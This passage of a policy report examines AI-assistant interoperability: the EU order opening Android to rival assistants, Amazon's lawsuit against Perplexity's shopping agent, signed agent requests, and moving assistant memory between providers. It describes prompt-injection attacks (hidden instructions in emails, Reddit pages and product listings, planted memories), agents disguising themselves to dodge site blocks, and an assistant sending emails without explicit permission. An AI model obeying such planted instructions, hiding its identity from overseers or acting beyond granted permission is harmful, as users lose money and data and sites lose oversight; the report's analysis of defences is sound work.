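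Anna can opt out of certification for a particular service on her own phone. An uncertified assistant could then use screen automation if she allowed it. A small developer whose application Google has rejected would still have a way to reach users, but a fraudster could also persuade Anna to opt out.

### Google's and Apple's objections

*Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, a blog post by two of Google's Android security managers (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026), presents the company's case. Twelve outside experts signed it in support of its call for the Commission to consult security specialists. Several of them work for laboratories that test or certify products, so they know the subject well but may also have an interest in who does the certifying.

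One objection is to the six open features, especially ambient data. Kleidermacher and Liderman say the order would give unvetted apps "continuous, hidden background access" to microphones and screens, which is exactly what malware developers want. "Hidden" seems exaggerated, because rivals will have to follow the same rules on consent and awareness as Google. But as Bologa points out, Anna may understand why an assistant needs to listen and still not know whether the company can keep the recording secure.

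The reason for putting ambient data on the open list is also unclear. Google may require a certificate before an app can lower the screen brightness, but not before it can stream sound from a user's surroundings. According to Bologa, the Commission refused to restrict the six features because rivals need only the access that Google's own services have. That reason applies equally to the five features it did restrict. Google can ask for a restriction again, and it has a good case on ambient data.

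Google's complaint about the bypass is also fairly strong. Kleidermacher and Liderman cite an estimate that people lost $442 billion to scams in one year. Many scammers keep a victim on the phone and talk them through a series of screens, and they could talk them through the bypass too. The damage would depend on the design. A one-day waiting period, for example, would give the victim time to hang up and ask someone. Google would have to show that the delay was strictly necessary and proportionate, since the order also forbids needless friction for rivals.

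The complaint about outside certifiers is weaker. Kleidermacher and Liderman say that certifiers could let an app in without any oversight by Google or the phone's manufacturer. But according to Ribera Martínez, Google approves the certifiers, can revoke any certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google doesn't have a veto over each application, and a company judging its own competitors probably shouldn't have one. Google knows more than a laboratory does about current attacks on Android phones, but it could share that information with the certifiers.

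A more basic problem is that nobody has settled how to certify an agent. Kleidermacher and Liderman note that the baseline AI security standard released by Europe's telecommunications standards body in December 2025 is high-level and doesn't yet cover the particular risks of agents. A laboratory can test whether an app encrypts its data, but it has no agreed way to measure how well an assistant resists instructions hidden in a product review.

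Assistants from the largest companies, including Gemini, have the same problem. Apple (2026) gives two examples in its response to the Commission's April draft. In January 2026 researchers disclosed an attack in which hidden instructions in an email made Microsoft's Copilot send out the user's personal data. In March researchers showed that excessive default permissions on Google's Vertex AI platform let a compromised model be used to attack the system it ran on. These findings are at least as good a reason to test everyone's assistants as to keep outsiders away from sensitive features, which is what Apple uses them to argue for.

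Before the Commission added certification, Apple complained that the draft relied on consent screens alone and gave Google no way to exclude a company it knew to be misbehaving. Certification and suspension largely address this complaint for the five restricted features. Apple also objected that Google would have to offer its on-device models to anyone, but this objection carries less weight because the decision covers only models that outside developers can already use.

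Two of Apple's warnings still apply because they concern features that stay open to any app:

- Under the draft, an assistant that Anna opened from inside another app could display its own content on top of that app and would receive a screenshot. A malicious one could copy the look of her bank and show her a false login page. She would have to install the malicious app and call it up while she was banking, so the attack needs her cooperation, but fraudsters are good at getting that.
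- More wake words mean more accidental recordings. In 2017 a Burger King television advertisement deliberately set off people's Google Home speakers by saying "OK Google". If several assistants listen at once, there are more phrases to trigger. The Commission has left this feature until 2028, which gives Google another year to work on the problem.

Both companies add that the order conflicts with the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The R Street Institute's *House of Contradictions* explains that this law requires companies to minimise the number of ways into their systems, while the DMA requires Google to add some. Every assistant with screen automation is indeed another program that an attacker could take over. But screen automation is already on the phone for Gemini, and Google must still obey the Cyber Resilience Act when it opens the feature to others.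 The two laws seem compatible where certification works, but less so where an app needs no certificate or the user has bypassed certification.

Apple proposes instead that rival assistants send their requests to an agent built into the operating system, which would check each request against what Anna had asked for and then carry it out. The assistants would never touch her data or apps directly. This has a safety advantage, because a single checkpoint could block the gift card purchase whichever assistant attempted it, and could keep a single log for all the assistants. However, the platform's owner would see every request its competitors' customers made, and no rival could do anything the owner's agent couldn't. AT&T's protective devices put telephone makers in much the same position.

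Both companies also argue that they have a stronger incentive than outside developers to protect users. Colville (2026), in *Google and Apple’s Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy*, attacks arguments of this kind as lobbying. The companies do gain if regulators believe them, but Bologa more usefully concludes that regulators should test each security claim and accept it if it holds up, whoever profits.

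### The complaint that Google keeps too much control

Ribera Martínez makes the opposite criticism of the order. She observes that the five restricted features are nearly the same as the five that matter most to a rival, because they let it perceive what the user is doing and act on it. Until a rival has a certificate, users can call it up and it can listen, but for most users it can't carry out tasks such as ordering groceries.

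She also doubts that anyone can check whether Google applies its conditions fairly. The Commission can easily verify whether Google has granted a particular permission. But deciding whether an assistant has advanced reasoning or is adequately hardened takes judgement, and Google either makes that judgement or chooses who does. She has similar doubts about suspension, because Google collects the evidence and decides whether it is consistent. She says Google's existing tools for disabling apps remotely have a record of false alarms.

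The two sides' concerns are hardest to reconcile over suspension. If Google has to prove its case to an outside body before it acts, an assistant may go on buying gift cards for a week. But letting Google act alone may tempt it to suspend a successful rival over a minor fault, as Meta might be tempted to do on WhatsApp. The usual solution is to let the company act at once and require it to justify the decision within days. A body that Google appoints is a poor choice to review that justification.

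The order also departs from what the Commission told Apple in March 2025. That decision applied Article 6(7) to iPhone features for connected devices such as watches and headphones. In it, the Commission wrote that a gatekeeper can't have discretion over which companies benefit. It also said that the EU's legislators had considered cybersecurity and data protection as possible justifications for refusing access, but had settled on integrity alone. It added that a gatekeeper can't refuse other companies because it doesn't trust them, since outsiders can't verify trust. Yet several of the new conditions for Android, such as the developer's reputation, are close to a test of whether Google trusts the company.

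Ribera Martínez thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission sees agents as riskier than accessories. That would be reasonable, since headphones might leak a conversation but can't spend the user's money. The legal argument is harder to make. If integrity excludes security and privacy when Apple relies on it, Google needs some other basis for conditions that are mostly about security and privacy. The newer, broader reading is more useful for safety, because a hijacked assistant usually harms its user rather than the operating system. But it also gives Google more room to keep competitors out.

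Outsiders will also see less of how Google complies than they would have under the April draft, which required Google to supply publishable versions of five kinds of report, including monthly ones. Under the final order, Google must automatically supply a publishable version of only the last report on each feature, and of the others only if the Commission asks. Suppose that in March 2027 Google was building screen automation that worked smoothly for Gemini but stopped for rivals whenever the screen turned off. A monthly public report might have let a developer spot this and complain while there was time to fix it, but under the final order the developer may not find out until August.

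Ribera Martínez compares this with a distinction that two political scientists drew in 1984. In "fire alarm" oversight, outsiders watch for problems and alert the regulator. In "police patrol" oversight, the regulator looks for problems itself. The Commission has moved towards police patrol oversight, which needs more staff. For two years, it will monitor Google closely, and Google must send it regular progress reports.

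She also criticizes a change in the wording on wake words. The draft required Google to create or open an API, a documented interface that any developer can call and test. The final text requires only that rivals have "the ability" to register a wake word. Google could satisfy that in several ways, some harder for outsiders to examine. This objection is probably less serious than the one about reports. Even an API can work badly, so someone would have to compare results in either case, for example by timing Gemini and a rival on the same shopping list.

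### What an access test could look like

Google's draft terms are due on 1 February 2027, so outsiders will soon be able to comment on what "adequately hardened" should mean. Bologa proposes tests in which an assistant rearranging a meeting would have to deal with a malicious invitation, an attempt to send data to a service the user hasn't approved, and a calendar permission the user has withdrawn. The results would show which safeguards worked and which failed, and the certifiers and the Commission would get the sensitive details.

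The grocery order could be used for similar tests. A tester could plant an instruction to buy gift cards in a product review and see whether the assistant obeyed. The tester could also withdraw access to the shopping list halfway through and see whether the assistant stopped using it or kept working from a copy. Another test might check whether the assistant pays without explicit permission. Bologa mentions a researcher who reported in *Nature* that ChatGPT had sent emails from their account without explicit permission, after they had told it only to "continue". An assistant that treats "continue" as permission to send an email might also treat it as permission to pay.

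These tests check behaviour, so they address Google's concerns much more directly than a review of a company's policies would. They are also harder to misuse against a competitor than a judgement about reputation, because another laboratory can repeat the tests.

Bologa wants Google's own assistant to take the same tests as its rivals wherever it has comparable abilities. This would expose any condition Google had written to favor itself. It might also give users safety comparisons they currently lack. If certifiers published how Gemini and its rivals handled the same hidden instructions, Anna could choose an assistant partly on safety.

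A good result would still have limits, because attackers will adapt to any test they can read about. If the provider replaces the model, a certificate issued in May could also be out of date by September. Repeating the full four-week assessment for every new model would be slow and expensive. Running a short set of automatic tests on each new version and a full assessment once a year seems more realistic.

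Bologa also suggests that the terms should draw on the work of the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act and has sent more than 30 AI companies requests for information on safety, security and copyright. It would be wasteful for one part of the Commission to collect evidence on how agents fail while another approved access conditions without using it.

### The appeal and the features Europe may not get

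Google has appealed the Android order and a separate decision, made the same day, that requires it to share search data with competitors. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that the company confirmed both appeals. In the Android case, T-639/26, Google and its parent Alphabet asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the decision in full or in part, according to Digital Policy Alert.

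Headlines quoting Google's warning of "irreversible harm" can mislead, because the warning was about search data, not Android. Sood (2026), in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*, shows that a Google executive was concerned about the medical and personal questions people type into a search engine. On Android, Google argues that the system is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). Google also says that both orders would weaken privacy and create security risks. For now the deadlines stand, starting with the draft terms in February.

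Even if Google loses in court, it could comply by giving Gemini less access, because Article 6(7) entitles rivals to the same access as Google's own services. Daring Fireball's *Guidance to Google for AI Interoperability on Android* (2026) describes this as one possible outcome, with Gemini becoming an ordinary app in the EU or being removed from the system altogether. It also predicts that new AI features will reach Europe late or never, because Google will have to make each one work for rivals before launching it.

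In June 2026 Apple announced a new assistant, Siri AI, but said it would not release it on iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* says that regulators had rejected all of the company's proposals for supporting other assistants safely. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports that each side blamed the other. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the matter with the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, on 30 June. The next day, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that EU iPhones still did not have Siri AI.

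Google has a lot to lose from such a step, since Gemini reaches many Europeans through their Android phones. If it took the step anyway, Anna could no longer order groceries hands-free, but there would also be no risk of a hijacked assistant adding gift cards to her order.

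## Amazon v. Perplexity: agents that use a site without its permission

The European Commission ordered Google to let rival assistants operate Android apps. On the web, an agent often needs no such order because it can use the same pages that human customers use. In November 2025 Amazon sued to keep an agent made by the AI company Perplexity out of its store. An appeals court sided with Perplexity in August 2026, but only on whether the agent broke anti-hacking law. Amazon has since begun blocking Meta's agent too.

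Agents that use a site without its permission weaken lock-in, because they make services work together even when one of the companies objects. They also tend to hide that they are agents, so the site can't oversee them.

### Web pages as an interface

Suppose Anna asks Comet, Perplexity's web browser, to order coffee filters from Amazon. Comet works much like Google Chrome but includes an optional agent called the Assistant. As appeals court judge Milan Smith describes it in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them from Anna's computer to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on what to do next. It then uses Amazon's links, buttons and forms as Anna would, in a browser where she has already logged in, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

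An official interface, or API, gives the site much more control. A developer usually has to register and accept terms, and the site decides what data to release and how many requests to allow. Amazon has an API for affiliates, websites that earn commission by sending it customers. But Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla engineer, reports that the API's terms forbid apps that imitate Amazon's own shopping functions. An agent like Comet's uses the web page instead of an API, so it can skip the sponsored products and rank the coffee filters by whatever Anna cares about. Amazon has commercial reasons to dislike this.

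### Whether the agent must identify itself

In late 2024, before Comet existed, Perplexity was placing orders for its users through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, which made returns difficult. Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), wrote in the letter *Demand to Cease and Desist* that Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms. In August 2025 Amazon found Comet's agent shopping in customers' own accounts. Amazon asked Perplexity to make the agent identify itself and blocked the agent when Perplexity refused. Kaba says that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

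The argument centred on the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to each site to identify itself. Comet's string named Chrome. Amazon called this a disguise, but Educated Guesswork points out that the browsers Vivaldi and Brave often do the same, because many sites disable features for browsers they don't recognise. Even Chrome's string mentions Mozilla and Safari, so using Chrome's name is weaker evidence of deception than it sounds. Still, Vivaldi's string hides only the browser's brand, while Comet's also hid that software was doing the shopping. The two sides dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon's first block.

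In its letter, Amazon demanded that Comet's agent identify itself and that Perplexity respect Amazon's decisions about agents. Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that its AI products were not allowed in the store, so an agent that identified itself would probably be blocked. Perplexity called the letter bullying and said people should be free to choose their own shopping assistants, as Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported.

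### The security claims

Amazon also argued that Comet put its customers at risk. Kaba cited reports that a single malicious link could make the Assistant steal data, and that Comet had opened an obvious phishing email, visited the fraudulent site and asked the user for their bank login. According to PPC Land, Perplexity replied that login details stay on the user's device.

That reply answers only part of the concern, because an attacker who hijacks the agent doesn't need Anna's password if she is already logged in. The browser company Brave showed how this could happen by asking Comet to summarise a Reddit page containing hidden instructions. Comet followed the instructions, and the attack took over the user's Perplexity account and extracted email from their Gmail.

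The appeals court nonetheless found Amazon's evidence weak. Perplexity said Amazon's own expert couldn't fully reproduce the risks, and that Perplexity had since dealt with them. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. The court was judging the evidence for an injunction, so its finding doesn't establish that Comet is safe.

Amazon could also reduce some of the risk itself. Educated Guesswork distinguishes between instructions that reach the agent from another website and those hidden in Amazon's own pages, such as in a product photo. A browser could in principle block the first kind by keeping sites separate. The second kind is harder for the browser to block because the agent has to read the page to do its job, but Amazon could check sellers' photos for such instructions before publishing them. Neither company can rely on detection alone,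 since research on general defences has so far been discouraging.

### What the courts decided

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", Courthouse News reported. She barred Perplexity from using agents in customers' accounts and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had collected, according to Mondaq. The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended it during Perplexity's appeal.

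On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The federal law applies to whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges concluded that Anna, in effect, accesses Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as her tool. They worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable as Perplexity's accomplices.

Amazon argued that Perplexity must be doing the shopping, because the agent stops working if it loses its connection to Perplexity's servers. The blog Educated Guesswork replies that this dependence is incidental, since Perplexity could put a smaller model on the customer's computer and the agent would work without that connection. But the blog also notes that a browser maker could send its own commands through a customer's browser without the customer asking. The court left open whether a company with that much control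 would be "accessing" the site.

Smith wrote that the ruling did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what its agent does. If the Assistant bought €400 of gift cards by mistake, for example, the ruling would not settle who should pay. It also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges and relies on contract law rather than hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity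 back to court* (2026).

That weekend Amazon had also started blocking Muse, Meta's new personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that unauthorised agents violate the Conditions of Use the customers had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that it keeps anything users share in secure storage and that Muse can use a stored password without seeing it. A year earlier Meta had used its own terms to ban rival assistants from WhatsApp.

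### Can a site keep agents out?

In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Oxford researchers Marro and Torr (2026) argue that agents like these make interoperability cheap and "effectively unavoidable" for two reasons. First, connecting two services used to take weeks of programming because each stores its data differently, but an agent based on a large language model (LLM) can work out which fields match and write the connecting code. Second, if a company offers no API, the agent can use its website. A sufficiently advanced agent can do anything a person can do on a computer, so a company gains little by keeping its API closed.

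As evidence, they cite WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. The best score rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%. These scores show that agents can use websites, but they are weaker evidence about whether a determined site can stop them. Perplexity got around Amazon's first block within a day, by Amazon's account, but Amazon later detected and blocked Muse even though Muse did not identify itself.

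Marro and Torr concede that sites will try to stop agents. The network company Cloudflare already sends suspected AI crawlers through a maze of nonsense pages, and sites may feed agents false data or set puzzles that many people can't solve either. They also accept that agents can leak passwords to malicious pages. Agents may silently lose or garble data when a site changes its layout, and people who only supervise a task are slower to step in when something goes wrong.

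The most important lock-in risk is that shoppers may become tied to the agent instead of the shop. If millions of people shop through one agent, its provider can bargain with shops over access and favour those that pay. Anna could then buy her coffee filters from any shop but find it hard to leave the agent that chooses the shop for her.

Marro and Torr propose three layers of protection while an agent is working. A signed document would specify which sites the agent may use, what it may do with data, and how many requests it may send. A checker would compare every action with that document before the agent carried it out. If something still went wrong, a third layer would stop the agent or reverse what it had done. Anna's document might allow groceries but no gift cards, so if a hidden instruction told the agent to buy some, the checker would block the purchase. It is hard to make the checker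 fast enough, and accurate enough that it doesn't keep interrupting her. They also want agents to log which services they considered and why they chose one, so that outsiders can detect favouritism.

Most of this could run on the agent's side without the site's help. But Amazon could check whether an agent was staying within its limits only if the agent showed it the document and so revealed that it was an agent.

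### What an undeclared agent hides

Suppose a shop receives 1,000,000 orders in one day, 2,000 of them through the same agent, and a hidden instruction in a product listing makes the agent add gift cards to 300 of its orders. The shop could easily miss those 300, which are only 0.03% of all orders. If the agent had identified itself, the shop would see that 15% of the agent's orders had the same odd addition. It could then hold those orders, remove the listing and call the agent's provider.

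The provider could also notice, because its servers receive the screenshots. But customers who find gift cards on their bill will probably complain to the shop first. The shop's records show a logged-in customer using Chrome, so unless the customer mentions the agent, staff may assume the customer changed their mind and never tell the provider.

| | Official API | Web pages, declared agent | Web pages, undeclared agent |
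|---|---|---|---|
| What the shop sees | A key issued to a known company | The customer's account and the agent's name | The customer's account and an ordinary browser |
| Counting and limiting agents | Straightforward | Straightforward if the name is genuine | Only those it manages to detect |
| Tracing a fault to a provider | Through the key | Through the name | By guesswork, or by asking customers |
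| Refusing access | Cancel the key | Block the name | Keep finding new ways to detect the agent |

The last row shows why agents hide. If a shop refuses every agent that declares itself, a declared agent makes no sales there, while an undeclared one can make them until it's caught. So a strict ban is likely to keep out the agents that declare themselves and leave the shop with those it can't monitor. Amazon has a legitimate need to know which customers are using agents, but it weakened its case for disclosure by also demanding the right to exclude them.

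### Signed web requests

Requiring a truthful user-agent string wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the string is as easy to fake as a client's name in MCP. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, adds a digital signature, much as call signing does for telephone numbers.

The provider publishes its public key on its website. Its agent signs each request and states where to find the key, so the shop can check which provider the request came from. Under the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), the signature covers the shop's address, and the request must state when the signature was created and when it expires. A thief who copied a signed request therefore could not use it at another shop or reuse it for long.

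Engineers at Cloudflare and Google wrote the current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, took it up by September 2026, but it isn't yet a standard. Companies have begun using it anyway:

- OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's agent, according to the security company CHEQ.
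- Google signs only some of its agent's requests and calls the feature experimental in *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*.
- Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, said in May 2026 that signed agents could qualify for higher request limits and for certain actions, CHEQ reports.

An agent that signs its requests may still ignore the site's rules. Many sites publish a robots.txt file listing pages that automated visitors should avoid. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools follow it when they fetch a page for a user, but Google's agent does not. A signed request can still be harmful, as Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) points out and as signed telephone calls have shown. But the signature would have let the shop pick out the 300 orders.

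Signing is also harder for an agent like Comet's, whose requests come from the customer's computer. Perplexity would have to sign each request remotely or put a private key on every customer's machine, where someone might copy it. Like the messages in MCP and A2A, the signature doesn't identify the model the agent runs on.

### The power to refuse

Reliable identification also makes it easier to exclude agents for commercial reasons. Amazon launched its own AI shopping agents in 2025, and it earns money from sponsored products, which outside agents can ignore. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon replies that a food delivery app also has to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That comparison fits a single restaurant better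 than it fits the world's largest online marketplace. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, so OpenAI's signatures may not get its agents onto the site.

The companies that check signatures also gain power. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, began recognising signed bots on 1 July 2025, according to Crawlbase (2026). The same day, it started blocking AI crawlers by default and began a trial in which crawlers pay for access. Crawlbase sells tools for collecting web data, so it has an interest in criticising this, but the concern is reasonable. A large provider can afford to pay many sites or negotiate with them, while a new one may be shut out of most of the web, which would leave Anna with fewer agents to switch to.

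Researchers and journalists could lose access too. Someone investigating whether a shop's own agent steers customers towards dangerous products might need to send it hundreds of test orders, and the shop would have good reason to refuse any tester that identified itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute was among the groups that urged the Ninth Circuit to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws.

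Shopify's approach seems more promising than a ban because it gives agents a reason to identify themselves. A shop could go further and let signed agents buy ordinary goods without confirmation, but ask the customer to confirm gift cards or unusually large orders.

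## Leaving a personal assistant: memory, hidden records and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

Even if every shop admitted every agent, Anna might hesitate to switch, because hers has learned which coffee filters fit her machine and that Ben can't eat nuts. Anthropic and Google now let people copy such memories from a rival's assistant in a few minutes, but the copy leaves a lot out. Developers can't take an agent's full record to a rival either, because providers return part of it in encrypted form, and outside monitors can't read that part.

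People can also become attached to a particular model, and exporting their data can't replace it. OpenAI discovered this in August 2025, when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and had to bring it back within days.

### What an assistant stores

Suppose Anna has used ChatGPT for two years. Her account may hold:

- her chat history, meaning the full text of her conversations
- saved facts and instructions, such as "never place an order without asking me"
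- inferred preferences that she never stated, such as buying the cheapest brand of everything except coffee
- working files, such as a household budget

Agents can infer very personal things about their users. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* warns that an agent might notice that someone spends more impulsively when their calendar is full, or that they write emails in a certain tone when they are anxious. It adds that people often can't see what an agent has remembered. Providers have since improved this somewhat. Claude's settings, for example, now let users see and change what Claude remembers about them.

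### Moving from ChatGPT to Claude

Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* suggests that people may leave ChatGPT for Claude's coding abilities, or because they dislike OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense. To move her memories, Anna can use the prompt in Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*. She pastes it into ChatGPT to request every stored memory and anything else ChatGPT has learned about her, in her own words where possible. She then pastes the answer into Claude, which picks out the key information and saves it as separate entries for her to review.

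The result depends on how completely ChatGPT answers. The prompt ends with a request to confirm that nothing has been left out, but Anna has no easy way to check. Anthropic also calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude focuses on work and may not keep unrelated personal details. Claude might therefore lose Ben's nut allergy, which is probably the most dangerous thing for Anna's assistant to forget.

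| What Anna has in ChatGPT | Does it reach Claude? |
|---|---|
| Saved facts and instructions | Mostly, though Claude may drop personal details |
| Inferred preferences | Only those that ChatGPT puts into words, usually without the evidence behind them |
| Chat history | No, but Anna can download it and keep it |
| Working files | No, she has to move them herself |
| Connections to email, calendar and shops | No, she has to log in and set permissions again |

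Hjarni's *Move ChatGPT memory to Claude*, a software vendor's guide, points out that ChatGPT keeps its own copy and that the two memories then diverge. If Anna keeps using both and corrects a mistake in one, the mistake will remain in the other.

Gemini accepts more, including full chat histories from ChatGPT or Claude, and lets people continue their old conversations, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. Anna first has to request the archive from ChatGPT. TechCabal's *4 easy steps to move your ChatGPT memory to Claude* reports that it can take up to seven days to arrive. As of April 2026, Google did not offer either kind of import in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, or for work and school accounts. Google also uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. If Anna imported her full history, a second company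 would have everything she had told ChatGPT about Ben.

### Notes written by another model

A model given a pasted memory has to work from another model's notes. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested how well this works. They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each, and used random codes as answers so that models couldn't guess them. Two small open models, Llama and Qwen, each turned the histories into notes, then answered the questions from its own notes and from the other's.

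Llama's accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points when it used Qwen's notes, while Qwen's fell by 13.3 points when it used Llama's, probably because Qwen took better notes. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes kept about 86% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, compared with 65% for Llama's. When the models instead filled in a fixed form, with entries such as "Project A, deadline, Friday", it made almost no difference which model had filled it in.

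Goyal and Ray also tried to repair the inherited notes, aiming for 90% of the accuracy that the new model reached with its own notes. Rewriting the notes without the original history missed this target in all 48 cases. Rewriting them with the history reached it in 34 of 48 cases in one direction. Today's assistants are far more capable than these two models and probably take better notes, but they can't recover a fact that the notes omitted either. Anna should therefore download her chat history even if Claude can't import it.

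Inferred preferences are harder to move, because the records behind them keep changing. In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a list of "important contacts", defined as people with whom the user has had a certain number of one-off meetings in recent weeks. They invented a year of emails, meetings and tasks for each of a set of artificial people, changed some of the records or definitions, and asked four open models to work out the new values of items like this list. None got more than 25% right, although a program that applied the definitions exactly got at least 91%. A Claude model that could see every relevant record came close to the program's score.

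This suggests that a good model can keep an inference up to date if it has the records and the rule behind it. But Anna's import might contain only the sentence "Anna's close friends are Ben and Carla", and Claude would then have no way to tell when that stopped being true.

### Planted memories

An import can also carry an attack. New America describes EchoLeak, in which a prompt hidden in an email made an agent leak information from earlier conversations. Suppose a similar prompt on a shopping page tells Anna's assistant to remember that she always approves gift cards from a certain shop. If the assistant saves that instruction, it could affect every later order.

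Anna could then carry the false memory over to Claude, even if she were leaving ChatGPT because she thought it was compromised. Anthropic's export prompt includes a request for instructions like "always do X", so ChatGPT would probably list the planted one among Anna's own. Claude would receive it as text that Anna had pasted in herself.

Anna would probably spot an entry about gift cards when she reviewed the import, but she could easily miss a false one about which pharmacy she prefers. The export prompt asks for the date of each memory but not its source. If each entry named the conversation, email or web page it came from, she could delete everything that didn't come from her. The fixed form that Goyal and Ray tested has fields for the source. A new assistant could also treat imported entries as background information and ask her again before spending money.

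### Legal rights to move data

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to receive, in a structured, machine-readable format, the personal data they have "provided" to a company. They can also have the company send it directly to another company if this is technically feasible. The right applies when a company processes data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract, and Anna's conversations clearly qualify.

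Article 20 probably doesn't cover inferred memory. Under guidance that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2017, the data a person has "provided" includes data observed from their activity, such as a search history, but not anything the company infers from that data. Anna could demand her instruction about orders, but not the conclusion that she shops impulsively when tired.

The right of access in Article 15 does cover inferences. It doesn't require a machine-readable format, which used to make it much less useful for changing provider. Now that assistants can read ordinary text, Anna could paste the company's reply into a new assistant. However, the company has a month to answer and can extend that by two more months.

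Neither right obliges another company to accept the data. In April 2026, Europeans could therefore take their chats out of ChatGPT but couldn't use Google's tool to put them into Gemini.

The GDPR protects people, so the plumbing wholesaler couldn't use it to get the firm's own data. A wholesaler in the EU could try the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025 and gives customers of cloud services a right to switch providers. It probably covers many agents that run on a provider's servers. The provider can require at most two months' notice and must normally complete the move within 30 days. From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge for switching.

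The customer can take data its use of the service has generated, except for the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property. That data could well include the agent's discovery that one supplier often bills twice, because the agent learned it from the wholesaler's own invoices. A provider would have a stronger case for withholding the model's reasoning as a trade secret.

US law varies by state. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that residents' right to know what data a business holds about them includes inferences. *The Memory Wars* (2025) proposes the more direct solution of a legal duty to make all of an assistant's memory portable and to show users how it has been edited. The French competition authority only recommended portability.

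### Records that only the provider can read

The company that makes the wholesaler's invoice agent uses the model through an API, not a chat app. Most current models reason in text before they act, and this reasoning is often the best available explanation of what an agent did.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned all its reasoning to developers, but Claude 4 models returned a summary and an encrypted copy, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic's *Thinking* confirms that no setting now returns the original text. Recent Claude models also leave out the summary by default, though developers can request one, which a different model writes. During a job that uses tools, the developer has to send the encrypted copy back unchanged so that Claude can continue its reasoning.

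Google does much the same for Gemini. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes encrypted records of the model's reasoning that developers must return. These records work only within the same conversation, model and project.

Long jobs create another hidden record when the provider compresses a conversation that is nearing the limit of what a model can take in. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes the result as an encrypted item that carries forward the important information and reasoning but is "not intended to be human-interpretable".

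Some alternatives are easier to inspect. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes how developers can write their own summaries, but on recent models, any earlier messages they keep word for word then lose their reasoning. A draft of the Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to editors, has an optional field for an unencrypted summary that users can read.

*How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, an article by Mozilla.ai, argues that these records tie developers to a provider. Mozilla.ai has an interest in the argument because it is building a tool for managing models from different companies, but the providers' own documents support the article's main point. A developer can store the encrypted reasoning but can't translate it for a rival's model.

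The article also gives some idea of how much the hidden records help a model. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning between turns and compress long sessions. A developer who changed provider halfway through such a game would lose anything the old model had worked out but not written down in plain text.

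Most switches would cause a smaller loss than this. Each of the wholesaler's invoices is a short job, so the firm could change models between invoices and lose almost no reasoning. The loss is much greater for an agent that has been working on one project for a week. A developer also loses the earlier reasoning when switching between models from the same provider, such as from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5.

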